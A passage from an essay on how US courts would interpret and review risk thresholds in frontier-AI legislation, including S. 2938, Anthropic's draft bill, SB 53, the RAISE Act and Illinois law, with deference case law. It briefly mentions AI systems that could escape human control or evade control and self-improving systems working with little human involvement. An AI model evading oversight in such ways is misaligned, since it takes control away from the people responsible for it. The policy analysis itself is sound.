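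A developer would have little reason to sue over such a test, and probably no final agency action to challenge, but the results could matter in later litigation. If NIST spent three years measuring unreviewed research in the same way at several laboratories, an agency that later had to apply "substantially automates" would have comparable data and a method it had not invented for one company. Courts defer more readily to an established test. The same work might also establish a settled technical usage, which is still missing from developers' safety policies.

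Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the bill as a proposal in February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day.

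The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The AI can work autonomously for long periods on broad objectives, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and "potentially exhibit the capacity" to improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The definition would be hard to litigate. Tests might show a judge whether a system works alone for a week, but "potentially" and "could plausibly" would let the government rely on a possibility, and much would depend on how remote a possibility the judge thought Congress meant to include.

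But no developer duty depends on that definition. The Department would use it only to study how close systems are to superintelligence and to propose options to Congress, including nationalisation. A developer that disliked the Department's conclusion would therefore have nothing for a court to set aside. The Secretary of Energy may also propose a new definition of the systems the programme covers, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. The agency would thus have almost no power to set the threshold itself. If Congress approved a new definition, judges would interpret it de novo, like any other statutory text, and might give some Skidmore weight to the Secretary's explanation.

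Other bills apply to models or systems that fit a broad description of danger. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill on Senator Mark Warner's website covers models that show, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk. Unless another section lets an official define those terms, a court would face the same difficulty with "high" as with "substantially". According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The word "could" lowers what the government must prove, much as "may" did in the supply-chain statute that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic.

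### When Commerce must ask a judge

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill with a different procedure. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Politico obtained the confidential text. Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that Commerce could not shut down a model even if it agreed with the evaluator. It would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to order the suspension.

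Anthropic's draft keeps the FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, so it does not name automated research either. The main difference is that under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary first makes a finding, which the court then reviews. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove its case to the court as a party, so there would be no finding to review.

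If an agency reasonably finds that a system completed 60 tasks, a judge has to uphold that finding even if she would have counted 50. If Commerce came to her first, she would make the finding herself, and it would be 50. She would also decide mixed questions herself, including both what "imminent" means and whether this risk is imminent, so courts would not need to settle whether *Gray* and *Hearst* survive.

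The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Starbucks v. McKinney*, two weeks before *Loper Bright*. The National Labor Relations Board had asked a federal court to make Starbucks reinstate seven dismissed workers while the Board considered their case. The lower courts used a lenient test, under which the Board had to show little more than reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would have judges defer to the Board's preliminary view of the facts and the law. Judges must apply the usual test for an injunction, which requires the Board to show that it is likely to win. Unless Congress wrote a more lenient test into an AI statute, Commerce would probably face the same burden.

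The procedure has some advantages for the government. In the *DJI* case, the trial judge could not uphold the listing for reasons the Department had not given. As a plaintiff, Commerce would not be confined to an earlier explanation and could bring new tests and arguments to the hearing. But the developer could cross-examine the evaluator and call its own experts, and a secret test set would be harder to defend than the expert's withheld data was in *Biestek*.

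Appeals courts would again defer, but to the trial judge, under the method from *Lakeridge*, which the Supreme Court designed for appellate review of trial courts. Lawyers would still argue about which questions are law and which are fact, but the government would no longer benefit automatically when a question counted as fact.

That is a serious drawback if one thinks an expert agency is more likely than a judge to recognise a dangerous model in time. Lau and colleagues report that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told his followers that the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock, who found the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, so it has an interest in a demanding procedure.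 It has said it will reconsider the risk thresholds.

A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, which addresses the objection about speed but not the one about expertise. On the other hand, CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company with that experience might reasonably want a neutral person to review the evidence before a suspension.

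### State laws

The federal bills' sponsors have borrowed heavily from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

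California's SB 53 lets each developer write its own capability threshold and then makes that threshold enforceable. If a company promised in its framework to add security once AI doubled the pace of its research, the Attorney General could sue the company for failing to do so. No agency would have made a designation, so a trial judge would be the first to find the facts, as under Anthropic's federal draft. The judge would also have to interpret the company's definition, and it is uncertain whether to read it like a contract, a regulation or a promise to the public. A developer can avoid some of this risk by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. It can also leave automated research out of the framework, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

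If a California agency did interpret the law, the state's courts would follow their own rules on deference, not *Loper Bright*. The leading case is *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). The tax board relied on published summaries of its lawyers' opinions to tax musical instruments that Yamaha had bought tax-free for resale and then given away as promotion. An appeals court treated the summaries as nearly binding. The California Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that courts interpret a statute independently, giving an agency's view as much weight as the situation justifies.

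*Yamaha* resembles *Skidmore*, but the California court was more specific about when an agency has an advantage in interpreting a text. Its examples were texts that are technical, obscure, open-ended, or entangled with questions of fact, policy and discretion. "Substantially automates AI research" fits most of that description, so an agency's view of the phrase might get more weight in California courts than in federal courts, especially if senior officials had considered it carefully and kept to it. The court treated regulations made under lawmaking power delegated by the legislature separately. Courts mainly check that those regulations are within the delegated power and reasonably necessary.

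New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version uses nearly the same compute and revenue limits as SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California, New York has created an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that oversees developers and can make rules. Disputes over an agency's interpretation are therefore more likely in New York.

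The leading New York case, *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), involved a predecessor of that department. State law paid people injured in car accidents 80 percent of their lost earnings, up to $1,000 a month. The insurance superintendent's regulation applied the 20 percent reduction to the $1,000 limit, so nobody could get more than $800 a month. Someone who had lost $1,500 a month would get $800 under the regulation, but $1,000 if the limit were applied after taking 80 percent of the loss. New York's highest court chose the second method and gave the regulation no weight, because the question depended only on reading the statute. It added that courts do defer when applying a statute requires knowledge of how an industry operates, or an evaluation of factual data and the inferences from it.

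A New York court might therefore defer to a rule on how to estimate the compute used to build a model assembled from several earlier ones, since that depends on laboratory practice. It would probably not defer on whether an affiliate's revenue counts towards the $500 million. If New York adopted the example threshold, it would be hard to tell whether a court would defer on whether "automates" allows human supervision. The office could argue that the answer depends on how researchers supervise their systems, and the developer would argue that it depends on what the legislature meant.

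Rep. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at three state laws, which the office describes as closely related. The third is Illinois's SB 315. Illinois is interesting here mainly because its law of judicial review has an express rule for mixed questions. In *AFM Messenger Service v. Department of Employment Security* (2001), a delivery company argued that its drivers were independent contractors, so it owed no unemployment insurance contributions for them. The Illinois Supreme Court called this a mixed question, held that courts should overturn the agency's answer only if it is "clearly erroneous", and upheld the agency.

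Illinois courts review an agency's findings of fact even more deferentially and decide questions of law for themselves, though they have traditionally given substantial weight to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers. If an Illinois agency decided that a system doing 40 percent of a laboratory's research labour "substantially automates" that work, a judge would know which standard to use without having to work out what the law was in the 1940s. The parties could still dispute whether the agency had applied the phrase or interpreted it. These standards would not apply if the state sued a developer for a penalty, because the trial court would then decide the question first.

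### Preemption and the next Congress

Federal law may displace some of these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. SB 53 was already in force when the sponsors wrote the bill, so California could argue that its obligations are not new. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, and "new" might mean additional to the Act's own duties. A judge would decide between these readings de novo, even if Commerce had published its own interpretation.

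The clause may not survive in this form. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both houses in November, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

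Trahan's new version would reportedly add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which Lau and colleagues describe as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. If the drafters made that the definition, developers and the government would soon litigate how much human involvement counts as "little". A judge would decide the meaning of "little" de novo, unless the bill let Commerce define it.
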